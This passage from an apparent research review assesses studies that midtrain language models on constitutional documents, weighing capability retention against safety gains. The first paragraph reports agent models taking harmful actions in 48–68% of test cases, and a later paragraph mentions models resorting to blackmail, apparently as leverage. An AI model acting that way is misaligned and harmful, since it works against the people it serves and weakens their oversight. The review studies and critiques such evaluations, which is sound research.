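Li and colleagues' summary of their results includes no capability scores, which also makes the safety results harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's team found that training without tool calls sometimes made its model worse at using tools, and an agent that can't use its tools can look like one that refuses to do harm. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall in harmful actions from 68% to 5%, because the baseline was also trained on conversations without tools and still took harmful actions in 48% of cases.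 A test on ordinary agent tasks would show whether the model can still use its tools.

Google DeepMind reports that its early attempts at midtraining often severely reduced the models' capabilities. The team thinks it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant, so that the documents couldn't erase conversational skills. Mixing ordinary chat data into the later fine-tuning also helped. The final models' results were mostly flat in chat comparisons and on SWE-Bench, a programming test. OpenAI also found no significant difference on GPQA or competitive programming, even though it mixed no other data into its documents. But it ran these tests after extensive reasoning training, which could have repaired earlier damage.

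For the 120-billion-parameter model, Cho's team used four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Easy (the easier part of ARC) and PIQA (choosing the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task). On average, the midtrained models scored no lower than the control at any stage. This is reasonable evidence that they kept their general knowledge, but weak evidence that they kept abilities that need a longer written answer. Every test except GSM8K is multiple choice, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that such tests miss most of the damage. Scores on the three easiest tests are also likely to be close to their ceiling for a model of this size. GSM8K does require written working, but the last stage trained the models on GSM8K itself, so the final score partly measures that training.

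None of the four tests measures instruction following, which collapsed when Thinking Machines trained a model on documents. Such a collapse is less likely here because Cho's team taught instruction following after the document training, whereas Thinking Machines started with a finished assistant. The tests also leave out programming, tool use and over-refusal. The tutoring company would need to test all of these except perhaps programming.

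A model can forget some facts and learn others without its score on a test changing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore count lost and gained answers separately in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They found that continued pretraining on one subject caused moderate forgetting. Including general data in the training, as Cho's team did, is a sensible precaution. Liu, Neubig and Xiong found that it worked much better than switching entirely to specialised data in experiments with models of up to a billion parameters.

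The 120-billion-parameter study also lacks a model trained on the same constitutional content in conversation form during SFT. The control was not trained on that content, so the experiment shows that the content reduces blackmail but not that midtraining is the best time to teach it.

Kutasov and colleagues came closest to making the missing comparison. They converted each set of documents into conversations by having Claude write a question that each document would answer, and trained separate models on the two formats. The models trained on documents learned facts about the constitution better and invented fewer false details. The difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values, which are closer to a test of behaviour. The tutor's rule is short and easy to memorise, so conversations that include the reasons may work just as well for it.
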